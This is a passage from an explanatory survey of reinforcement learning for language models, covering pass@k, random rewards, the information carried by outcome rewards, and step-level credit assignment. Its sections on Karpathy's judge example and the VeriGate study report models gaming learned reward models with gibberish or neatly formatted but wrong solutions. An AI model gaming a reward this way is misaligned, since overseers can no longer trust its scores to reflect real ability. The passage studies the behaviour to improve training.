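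These results explain much of the disagreement. Mathematics tests often resemble the base model's training text, so reward training adds little at large $k$. Artificial tasks leave more room for improvement, provided the model can make some initial progress on them.

### Rewards for getting closer

Clay and colleagues tested coverage more directly by rewarding models for producing one film quotation about a box of chocolates. The models earned a reward only for the complete quotation.

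| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |

The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation. The researchers then used imitation to raise each model's starting chance of producing it to between 8% and 43%. Training with the same reward then raised all four models above 92%.

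Partial credit also helped, as it does with the 20-choice lock. When Qwen3-1.7B was rewarded more for text that needed fewer edits to match the quotation, its success rate rose to nearly 50%.

Clay and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from AIME 2025. The model solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with a reward for the final answer, and 92.2% after training with partial credit for five steps of the known solution. They conclude that detailed rewards can teach a model behaviour it would almost never have produced, and that the limit Yue and colleagues found comes from giving rewards only at the end.

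The experiment shows that partial credit makes a rare success much easier to reinforce, but it does not show that partial credit creates a general ability. By the pass@k standard, the model could already solve the problem, since a 3.9% success rate is five correct answers in 128 attempts. The researchers also made a version of the model that never solved the problem. With partial credit, that version reached more of the intermediate steps but still never got the right answer. Writing the reward required knowing the solution, and the researchers tested the model on the same problem they trained it on.

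### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that some models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. The gains were substantial for Qwen2.5-Math but inconsistent in other model families, such as OLMo. After training, Qwen2.5-Math also wrote code in its reasoning more often. If random rewards can raise a score, a higher score alone does not show that a model learned from the information in the rewards.

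Random rewards should have no average effect on the simplest policy gradient. If the reward $r$ is independent of the answer $y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}[r]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = 0$$

The last factor is 0 because the answers' probabilities must add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Any single run will still drift at random, and actual training methods differ from this simple one.

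Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gains from random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping in GRPO favours answers the model already prefers. If clipping limits the relative rise in a token's probability to 20%, a rare token soon reaches the limit, but a token that starts at 90% never does, because its probability cannot exceed 100%. Others think the Qwen models had seen the test problems in pre-training, or that random rewards harm accurate models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers to reinforce.

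Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the choice of questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved after training with random rewards on 100 mathematics questions, but after training on 10,000 varied questions from conversations, it hardly improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. A version of OLMo 3 got worse with either set. After training on the 100 mathematics questions, its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only 2 or 3 points. After training on the 10,000 varied questions, it got much worse on every test. Clay and colleagues think that random rewards on a narrow set of questions strengthen whatever the model already tends to do on such questions, which helps only if those tendencies are good. However, the narrow sets were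 also a hundred times smaller, so the effect may come partly from repeating the same questions.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use random rewards to measure what a model could learn to do without being told which answers are right. They worked mainly with saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. They found three stages:

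1. Early in pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards made much difference.
2. Late in pre-training, the model scored only 2.5%. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by 4.3.
3. Soon after the start of mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully chosen text, random rewards raised the average score by 26.8 points from 13.5%.

The second stage shows that a low score can reveal very little about what a model is ready to learn. It also shows that informative rewards can matter a great deal, since random rewards produced almost no improvement from the same starting point.

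In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the late pre-training model and the early mid-training model on the same answers with the same random rewards. The mid-training model gained more on average: 4.5 points versus 0.6 with one set of answers, and 13.7 versus 2.9 with the other. Both models were rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, so that number cannot explain the difference.

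Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a mathematics problem was kept, one run's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Training here seems to have brought out a general way of answering mathematics questions, since there were no real questions to learn from.

Across twelve mid-training versions, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 points, and the 26.8-point average came from only four of eight runs. The best run's score is also misleading, because choosing that run requires the correct answers that random rewards were supposed to leave out. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only be learning to express its existing ability more reliably, and they have not yet measured pass@k.

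### Gains that carry over to other tasks

If rewards mostly bring out existing abilities, training on one kind of task might improve others. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts per run. They varied the prompts and whether the reward came from a checking program or a reward model trained on human preferences.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024–2026) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
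|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with a checking program | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics with a reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The conversation score shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model, with a correction for length.

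Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. The model can hardly have learned to program from them, so the training probably helped it make better use of what it had already learned from text. Training on conversation raised the mathematics score by nearly as much, without any reference answers. The reward model may have supplied some information about correctness, since people tend to prefer correct answers.

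Conversational ability did not transfer as easily, and it improved most when both the prompts and the reward were suited to conversation. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a checking model on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3% for conversation. This limits what a simple reward for correctness can be expected to produce, because a reward based only on the final answer gives no credit for tone or a helpful explanation.

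Yin and colleagues also found that the trained models beat the base model on AIME for every number of attempts $k$ up to 32. This is consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose base models often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up.

### How far the results apply to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used small models and short training.

| Source | Parameters | Training with rewards |
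|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 million | 200,000 training samples |
| Yin and colleagues | Mainly 4 and 8 billion | 60 rounds, taking about three hours for the smaller model |
| Mao and colleagues | Mainly 7 billion | 500 steps |
| Yue and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | Up to 450 steps in their own runs |
| Wen and colleagues | 7 and 32 billion | About 400 steps in their own run |

R1-Zero, by comparison, trained for 10,400 steps. In slides for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Yue and colleagues report that their conclusion still held in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, which they describe as close to the frontier of mid-2025. They limit that conclusion to the RLVR methods then available in open research.

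A model of any size needs some initial success to learn from rewards, but the values of $k$ at which base models catch up with reward-trained ones are much less likely to apply to the frontier systems of 2026. A larger base model can make some progress on harder problems, and its developers can choose problems at the edge of its ability, give partial credit and let it use tools. They can also alternate rewards with imitation, as DeepSeek did for R1, so that each stage starts with a model that succeeds more often than the one before. After several stages, the original base model's pass@k is a poor guide to what the final system can do.

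New mathematical proofs by AI systems show that the systems can go beyond the solutions in their training text, but a proof alone does not show how much of the ability came from rewards. To find that out, researchers would need to give the base model the same tools and a comparable number of attempts. That comparison would take too much compute if the trained system solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and the base model solves it once in a billion.

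## How much a final reward can say about each step of reasoning

A reward for a correct answer arrives once, after reasoning that may run to thousands of tokens. Information theory puts a ceiling on how much a learner can get from it. The unit is the bit, the information in the result of one fair coin toss. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a surprising event carries more than an expected one. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, a right-or-wrong reward carries on average this many bits:

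$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A final reward that marks an answer only as correct or incorrect provides at most 1 bit of information per answer on average, when half the answers are correct. The average falls to 0.81 bits when a quarter are correct, and to 0.08 bits when one in a hundred is correct, because the learner could nearly always have predicted the failure. Spread over an answer of 10,000 tokens, 0.81 bits is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token.

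Pre-training, by contrast, gives a signal at every token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord says this signal carries at most about 16 bits per token, the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Because context makes most tokens fairly predictable, he estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. On that estimate, 10,000 tokens of text carry about 30,000 bits, while the reward for an answer of the same length carries at most 1 bit. For agents that use a million tokens on a task, the ratio is a hundred times larger.

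The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar complaint in an October 2025 interview with Patel, comparing the method to "sucking supervision through a straw". He also objected that training makes every token of a correct answer more likely, including the wrong turns the model took. A person who had solved the problem would instead go back and work out which parts went well. He still thought rewards were an improvement on imitation alone, because they let a model find solutions that people might never have come up with.

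### What a few bits can do

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's parameters and trains a much smaller set of extra ones. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, used the count of bits to predict that this small set should be enough to hold the little information that rewards supply. In one experiment, the company trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA for that model has 3 million parameters, and training only those worked as well as training all 8 billion. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

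Three million parameters can store far more than 320,000 bits, so this was a mild test. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) ran a much harsher one in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained only 13 numbers, each of which scales a fixed pattern of changes across the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Together the numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on the GSM8K word problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate example solutions raised it to only 83%.

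Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between training on rewards and training on example solutions to what each makes the model store. In training on rewards, the features that help an answer succeed correlate with high rewards, and the effects of the other features average out over many samples. An example solution has no label showing which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the incidental wording along with the method.

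The 15-point gain probably overstates how much the model learned from the rewards. In a second set of runs, the same model started at 88% on GSM8K, so part of the gain may depend on how the researchers posed the questions. Results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion, so training just 13 gave about two thirds of the full improvement. Those 13 parameters take up only 26 bytes, too little to hold much mathematics, so they must have been steering abilities already in the frozen parameters.

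That fits *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to Ord, which argues that most of the bits in pre-training concern which word comes next, and few of those words matter to whether a task succeeds. A reward has very few bits, but all of them concern the task. They are enough to make a small change to the model, but far too few to teach it a language. For example, choosing the best of 1,000 approaches that a model already uses takes about 10 bits, while matching each of 50,000 words to one of 50,000 meanings takes about 780,000 bits.

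The average of 0.08 bits also combines very different amounts. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each failure carries about 0.014 bits and the success carries 6.6. GRPO also gives more weight to a success when successes are rare. In a large group, a correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 when a quarter of the answers are correct and about 10 when one in a hundred is. That one success may reveal a method the model can use again, which could easily be more useful than 30,000 bits about how people phrase things. Ord grants the general point, noting that pre-training text includes the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards.

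Counting the bits in the reward also leaves out whatever a learner can work out for itself. AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess had three possible results each, so they supplied at most about 70 million bits. Ord estimates that a model gets that much from some 23 million tokens of text, which is tiny by pre-training standards. Yet AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from random parameters, because its search could apply the exact rules to every position. A low bit rate is therefore a serious obstacle to learning from scratch only when the reward is nearly the sole source of information.

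Ord expects the low rate to make models improve on the tasks that companies train them on and much less on others. The evidence is mixed. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics also improved programming, but it improved conversation much less than training on conversation did.

### Equal credit and its noise

GRPO's equal credit for every token is plainly wrong for any single answer, yet it points the right way on average. Consider one token, $a_t$, which the model chose after the text $s_t$. Across all the answers the model might write from there, the average final reward is the value of having chosen that token. In symbols,

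$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

where $R$ is the final reward, $b$ is the average reward for the question and $A(s_t,a_t)$ is the token's true advantage. The left side uses only the final result. The right side is what a learner with perfect knowledge of each token's effect would use.

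Over many answers, the pushes on useful tokens add up, while those on tokens that make no difference cancel out, as with the idle choices in the game with three forks.

The cancelling happens across answers, and within one answer the random pushes accumulate. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, treat the contributions of the tokens as roughly independent, each with variance $V$. The variance of the update from an answer of $L$ tokens is then about

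$$\text{Var}(g) \approx V L$$

To check this, they had Qwen2.5-7B write 128 answers to one mathematics question and measured how far each answer's update lay from the average of all 128. The squared distance grew in proportion to length, so an answer 100 times as long has about 100 times the variance. The typical size of the noise is the square root of the variance, or about 10 times as large.

The distinction matters for a figure in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models. The survey gives the same growth in total variance, but adds that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a one-turn task. This is right as a ratio of variances if every turn affects the result equally and independently, because each turn then accounts for a hundredth of the variance in the reward. As a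 ratio of standard deviations, it is only 10 times worse, but a learner would still need about 100 times as many episodes to average the noise down to the same level. Real tasks seldom spread the credit so evenly. If one turn decides everything, its signal is as strong as in a one-turn task, although the other 99 turns still add noise to the update.

He et al. reduce the noise without working out which tokens mattered. They weight each answer in inverse proportion to its length and keep the total weight fixed. For two answers of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the variance of the combined update is 36% lower than with equal weights. On an arithmetic puzzle called CountDown, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way took 375 steps to reach the accuracy that had otherwise taken 1,000. The method assumes that long and short answers would, on average, push the model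 in the same direction. That is doubtful if the model writes long answers when it tries a different approach.

### Credit as a change in the chance of success

A more direct remedy is to give each step its own credit. A natural definition is the amount by which the step changed the model's chance of getting the answer right:

$$c_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the text after step $t$. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value $V$ of a piece of text is the chance that the model will continue from it to a correct answer. Suppose this chance is 0.25 before the model starts, and the model then solves the problem in three steps.

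| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Step credit | Equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a useful substitution | 0.75 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Restates the problem | 0.75 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Finishes the calculation | 1.0 | +0.25 | +0.75 |

The step credits add up to 0.75, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.25. They always do, because each intermediate chance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

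$$\sum_t c_t = R - V(s_0)$$

If the model had made a mistake in the last step, the chance would have fallen from 0.75 to 0, and that step's credit would have been −0.75. The substitution would have kept its +0.5. Equal credit would have given all three steps −0.25, discouraging the one good step along with the mistake.

This is the prediction error of temporal-difference learning when reward comes only at the end and there is no discounting. Zhang traces a version of it to RUDDER, a 2019 method that trains a network to predict the final return from part of an episode and credits each step with the change in the prediction.

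The true chances are unknown, so a learner has to estimate them. It can stop after a step, have the model finish the answer many times and count the successes. With 16 continuations, an estimate of 0.75 has a typical error of about 0.11, which is larger than the credit most steps would earn. Asking a language model to judge the step takes less compute, but Karpathy warned in the interview with Patel that a model soon learns to produce bad outputs that the judge scores highly. In his example, a model learned to trail off into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored as perfect. Even with exact chances, a lucky guess at the right number would earn as much credit as a sound derivation, because the final reward depends only on the answer.

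The chance of success also depends on who finishes the answer. Suppose a clever substitution leads to algebra that the model usually gets wrong, so the chance of success falls from 0.25 to 0.1. The substitution then gets a credit of −0.15, even though an expert would call it the key to the problem. If the model does finish correctly, the rest of the answer gets +0.9, and the total is still 0.75.

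*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that this kind of disagreement does not change which policy is best. A designer can use the advantages of any policy, strong or weak, as step rewards, and the policy that maximises their total also maximises the original reward. But a learner that improves by small changes may never find that policy, because the −0.15 discourages it from trying the substitution.

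They also show that rewarding each step with the chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, can produce a worse policy. For example, a reasoning model whose chance of success stood at 0.75 could restate the problem ten times and receive a total reward of 7.5. If the reward were the change in that chance, it would receive nothing for the repetition.

### Whether outcomes are enough to learn from

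Paying people to mark every step of a solution is expensive, so it would be useful to know how much a learner loses without the marks. Jia and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it loses surprisingly little. They start with $n$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps each, with only the total reward for each episode. They assume that every step has a true reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and that these rewards add up to the total. The learner takes a list of $N$ candidate rules for step rewards and picks the rule whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then carries on as if someone had supplied the step rewards. For any policy, the error in its estimated return is at most about

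$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage: it is the largest number of times more often that the policy takes some action in some state than the policy that produced the records. To keep the error fixed, the number of episodes has to grow with the cube of $H$, so doubling the number of steps could require eight times as many episodes. Researchers had feared exponential growth, in which each extra step multiplies the requirement.

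When paths cross at a shared state, errors in individual steps that cancel out in the recorded episodes also cancel out in new episodes through that state. Suppose two different beginnings, with errors $a$ and $b$, lead to the same state, and two different endings, with errors $c$ and $d$, lead away from it. If all four combinations have the right total, then $a+c$, $b+c$, $a+d$ and $b+d$ are all 0. So $a$ equals $b$, $c$ equals $d$, and any path through that state still has the right total.

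In a language model's reasoning, the state is the whole text so far, so two answers that differ in one early word never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a method of training on human preferences, that coverage then has to hold for complete answers. Suppose a good answer requires 20 particular choices, and the policy that produced the records made each of them half the time. A good policy is only twice as likely to make the right choice at each step, but it is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to produce the complete answer, and this larger ratio is the $C$ that matters here. The theorem therefore gives a much weaker guarantee for long written arguments than for robots that return to the same positions.

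The theorem also defines a step reward more narrowly than the term suggests. For a mathematics problem with a right-or-wrong reward, giving 0 to every step except the last satisfies the definition, even though these step rewards add no information to the final reward. A teacher's judgement that the third step is sound does add information, but the theorem does not cover how much that information helps. The theorem also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates, and it counts the episodes needed, not the computation needed to learn from them.

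That result uses records fixed in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that gathers its own experience. The agent again needs only moderately more episodes with outcomes than with step rewards, roughly $H$ times as many, provided that some fixed mixture of experience covers everything the candidate policies might do and the agent's candidate functions are rich enough.

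But they also show that short episodes don't guarantee that the total reward is enough to learn from efficiently. They construct a family of two-step problems in which the agent knows exactly how its actions change the state and has to learn only the reward, which depends on $d$ unknown numbers. If the agent sees a reward after each step, a number of episodes proportional to $d^2$ is enough, but if it sees only the total, the number needed grows exponentially in $d$. Doubling $d$ multiplies the first number by four and roughly squares the second.

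### Replaying an action and reading the logs

These theorems concern how much data a learner needs. Zhang asks whether the data could reveal an action's effect at all, however much of it there was. The survey defines the effect by comparing the action with a stated alternative, from the same state and with the same rules for everything that follows:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \text{action},\, z\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \text{alternative},\, z\right]$$

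Here $z$ is the complete state just before the choice, including anything the agent cannot see. Zhang's first result is that restoring $z$ lets a researcher measure this effect without bias. Suppose a programming agent either reads the documentation or guesses at a command. The researcher restores the computer to the same state 200 times, and the agent succeeds in 70 of 100 runs after reading and in 40 of 100 after guessing. Reading has an estimated effect of +0.3, with a typical error of about 0.07. The effect could be different if reading were compared with another action, or if a more capable agent finished the task.

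The second result is that text logs alone may not even show whether an action helped or harmed. For example, an agent might restart a server whenever its warning light is on, and only then. The log does not record the light, and every logged run succeeds.

| Light | Agent's action | Logged result | Other action in world A | Other action in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Restarts | Success | Failure | Success |
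| Off | Does not restart | Success | Success | Failure |

If the light is on half the time, restarting raises the chance of success by ½ on average in world A, because leaving the server alone would have failed when the light was on. In world B, restarting lowers the chance by ½ on average, because it would have failed when the light was off. The logs are identical in both worlds, so no analysis of them can show which world produced them, however many runs are recorded.

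The problem arises when an agent reacts to something the log leaves out. When a model reasons in text alone, the text so far contains everything it has written and read, and the training system picks each token at random according to known probabilities. Nothing hidden influences both the choice and the result, so equal credit can adjust the model in the right direction on average. A researcher can also replay the reasoning easily by feeding the text back in up to any point. Zhang notes that this replay is not quite exact, because the model's internal state after rereading the text can differ slightly from its state when it first wrote it.

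Agents that use tools are harder to study because websites, databases and other programs have states that a transcript may not show. A researcher can often restore a test computer from a saved copy, but not an inbox after the agent has sent an email and someone has replied. Of 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang examined in full, 19 explicitly dealt with limits on replay and 10 with hidden information.

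## Experiments that give credit to steps, tokens and tool calls

The first researchers to give language models credit for individual steps paid people to mark the steps. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with rewarding only final answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Both led to about the same share of wrong answers, and rewarding answers needed much less labelling. In the best results, the share of right answers that rested on a faulty step fell to 3.4%, from 14.0% in earlier work. Reaching that level took either marks for steps or a learned reward model whose scores resembled those marks.

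OpenAI collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems as right, wrong or neutral. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. They then used it to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The solutions it scored highest were right for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

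That is good evidence that step labels help to judge finished solutions. But the researchers did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Training is a harder test, because a model in training can learn to write whatever scores well, whether or not it is correct.

### Step credit from extra attempts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human markers with a model that finishes the solution several times from the end of each step. In the simplest version, a step counts as good if any of these continuations reaches the right answer. A process reward model then learns to predict these labels. Training Mistral-7B with the reward model's step scores raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

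Such labels are easy to produce but can be wrong. Suppose a step contains a mistake, but the model still has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer, by luck or by correcting itself. With eight continuations, there is an 83% chance that at least one reaches the right answer and the bad step is labelled good.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, use the continuations directly and train no process reward model. In place of PPO's value network, they have the model finish the answer $K$ times after each step and average the rewards:

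$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k,\qquad \hat A_t=\hat V(s_t)-\hat V(s_{t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the text after step $t$ and $R_k$ is the reward of continuation $k$. After the last step, the actual reward replaces $\hat V(s_t)$. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, the change in the chance of success, estimated by sampling. Zhang's survey of credit assignment gives a different formula, the final reward minus $\hat V(s_{t-1})$. If a correct answer included a useless restatement made when the chance of success was 0.75, that formula would give the restatement an advantage of +0.25, while VinePPO's would give it 0.

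The difference between two such estimates is even noisier than either one, and the sampling takes a lot of compute. For an answer of ten equal steps, sampling nine continuations from the start of each step adds about as many tokens as 50 complete answers.

VinePPO beat PPO on GSM8K and MATH. It matched PPO's best accuracy with up to nine times fewer updates and up to three times less running time, because better credit assignment made up for the extra sampling. Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested PPO's value network and found that it was barely better than chance at picking the best of several possible next steps.

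Measuring one step at a time can misjudge steps that work only together, the problem Minsky saw in Friedberg's program. SCAR, which Cao and colleagues designed in 2025 for training on human preferences, handles this with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a segment's contribution over every order in which the segments could have been added. Suppose a solution has a 10% chance of success without two key ideas, 30% with either one and 90% with both. Each idea adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so each gets a credit of 40. The two credits add up to the whole improvement of 80 points. An exact calculation for 20 segments would require evaluating about a million combinations, so SCAR samples some of them.

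### How models exploit learned step scores

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 but abandoned them, for reasons given in its longer account of the work. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and even harder to tell whether that step is right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps by hand. DeepSeek also considered reward hacking inevitable once a learned model supplied the step rewards, and retraining that model would have taken more compute and complicated the process. It still thought such models were useful for ranking finished answers.

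In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) provide some of the clearest evidence of this kind of hacking. They trained small Qwen models on mathematics with a reward equal to the product of all the step scores, whether or not the final answer was right. On a set of hard questions, the product rose quickly while accuracy stayed almost flat. The model had learned to write long solutions with neatly numbered steps, and the process reward model scored these solutions highly even when they contained a basic mistake.

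To check that the scores were misleading, Agrawal and colleagues scored the same solutions with a second process reward model that had not been used in training. The exploiting model averaged 0.51 from the process reward model used in training and 0.03 from the second. A model trained with their method averaged 0.20 and 0.14, in that order. Both models got fewer than 2% of the answers right, so the exploiting model's much higher score from the first process reward model came with no real gain in accuracy.

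Part of the problem is how a method combines the scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) blames the usual practice of adding them up. A solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 totals 2.8, although the third step probably ruins the answer. A sound two-step solution with scores of 0.6 and 0.6 totals only 1.2. A model can also raise its total by adding easy steps.

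Their method, PURE, judges each point in a solution by the worst step still to come:

$$G_t=\min(r_t,\,r_{t+1},\,\dots,\,r_T)$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The first three steps of the flawed solution then get 0.1 and the last gets 0.9, while both steps of the sound one get 0.6. Padding can no longer help. In experiments with three base models, training on sums collapsed almost at once. PURE reached about the same accuracy as training on final answers in 30% of the steps. The best model also used checked answers for a tenth of the training problems, which further reduced the hacking. Taking the minimum stops a model from hiding a bad step behind good ones, but it cannot help when the process reward model gives a bad step a high score.

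### Using step scores only when every answer fails

GRPO often gets no signal from hard questions, because every sampled answer is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that, before training, got no reward on 46% of the questions in MATH and 83% of those in a harder set. One pass of GRPO through the questions reduced these shares only to 40% and 78%.

Their method, VeriGate, uses step scores only on such questions. If a group of answers contains both right and wrong ones, training is ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are wrong, each step gets its own score plus the scores of all later steps. For example, three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 get 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. VeriGate then compares these sums with the average over all the steps in the group, so raising every sum equally has no effect. Answers with more steps can still get larger sums, a weakness that PURE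 removes, but in VeriGate this affects training only when all the answers are wrong.

The headline gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one are averages of relative improvements on six tests. The average score rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. On one test, the larger model's 50% relative gain came from solving three of 30 problems instead of two. The averages for several versions of the small model are more informative.

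| Training method | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| GRPO with final-answer rewards | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO with final-answer rewards | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, on every question | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| Separate step credit, on every question | 21.7% |
| VeriGate: separate step credit, only when all answers fail | 27.8% |

Most of the gain came from using the step scores only on questions where every answer was wrong. With that limit, even combining them into one score for the whole answer came within 1.1 points of VeriGate. Without it, both ways of using the step scores did worse than ordinary GRPO. So the main benefit seems to come from giving the model something to learn from when every answer fails, rather than from assigning credit more finely.

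### Rewards for the reasoning as well as the answer

Three other comparisons from 2026 changed the reward but kept GRPO's equal credit for every token. They test whether a more informative score for the whole answer helps, not whether each step should get its own credit.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. They rewarded one version for its final answer. They rewarded another for the share of its steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for answers much longer than the reference. Other versions received a mixture of the two rewards. The first column of results covers all 1,319 test questions, and the other two cover a selection of 45.

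| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Steps that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| Steps 90%, final answer 10% | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

Rewarding steps raised accuracy by 10 points. One likely reason is that five wrong answers to a question usually contain different numbers of right steps, so the group still provides a signal. But the step reward also uses intermediate results from the reference solution, which the final-answer reward does not. Adding step reward did not always help, since accuracy with 10% of the weight on steps was 49.3%, lower than with final answers alone.

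According to the paper's abstract, step rewards make reasoning more valid, yet the model trained on steps alone had the least valid reasoning of the three. Its solutions were also the longest and often contradicted themselves. With only 45 questions, 22% and 40% are 10 and 18 solutions, so these figures are rough at best.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, worked with artificial stories in which people sell, lend, break and repair objects. In deductive questions, the model has to follow the events and say, for example, who holds the ball at the end. In abductive questions, it has to work backwards and supply an event missing from the story. The researchers pre-trained a model with 107 million parameters on such stories and then used GRPO with this reward:

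$$R=\begin{cases}\lambda P+(1-\lambda) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

$P$ is 1 if the whole written reasoning matches the correct sequence of events and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tried six weights from 0 to 1. With a weight of 0, which rewards only the answer, training lowered the model's abductive score below its starting level. A weight of 0.2 was enough to restore it, while deductive gains were largest at 0.8.

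The way GRPO scales rewards may explain why such a small weight was enough. Suppose all six answers to a question are right, but only three have correct reasoning. With a weight of 0.2, those three get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.8. The average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as with a weight of 0.8. With a weight of 0, all six rewards are equal, so the model gets no training signal towards correct reasoning.

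The drop appears on the study's own measure, which counts a solution only if both the answer and the full reasoning are right. A model rewarded for answers alone could therefore have lost points for skipping steps even when it named the missing event. Zhu and colleagues also made only one training run for each setting.

Partial credit can help even when it is given only for the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One reward was 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Another gave credit for shared words. With this reward, answering "New York" when the reference is "New York City" earns 0.8, because both words are correct but one of the reference's three words is missing. A third reward added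 a small minimum for answers in the right format.

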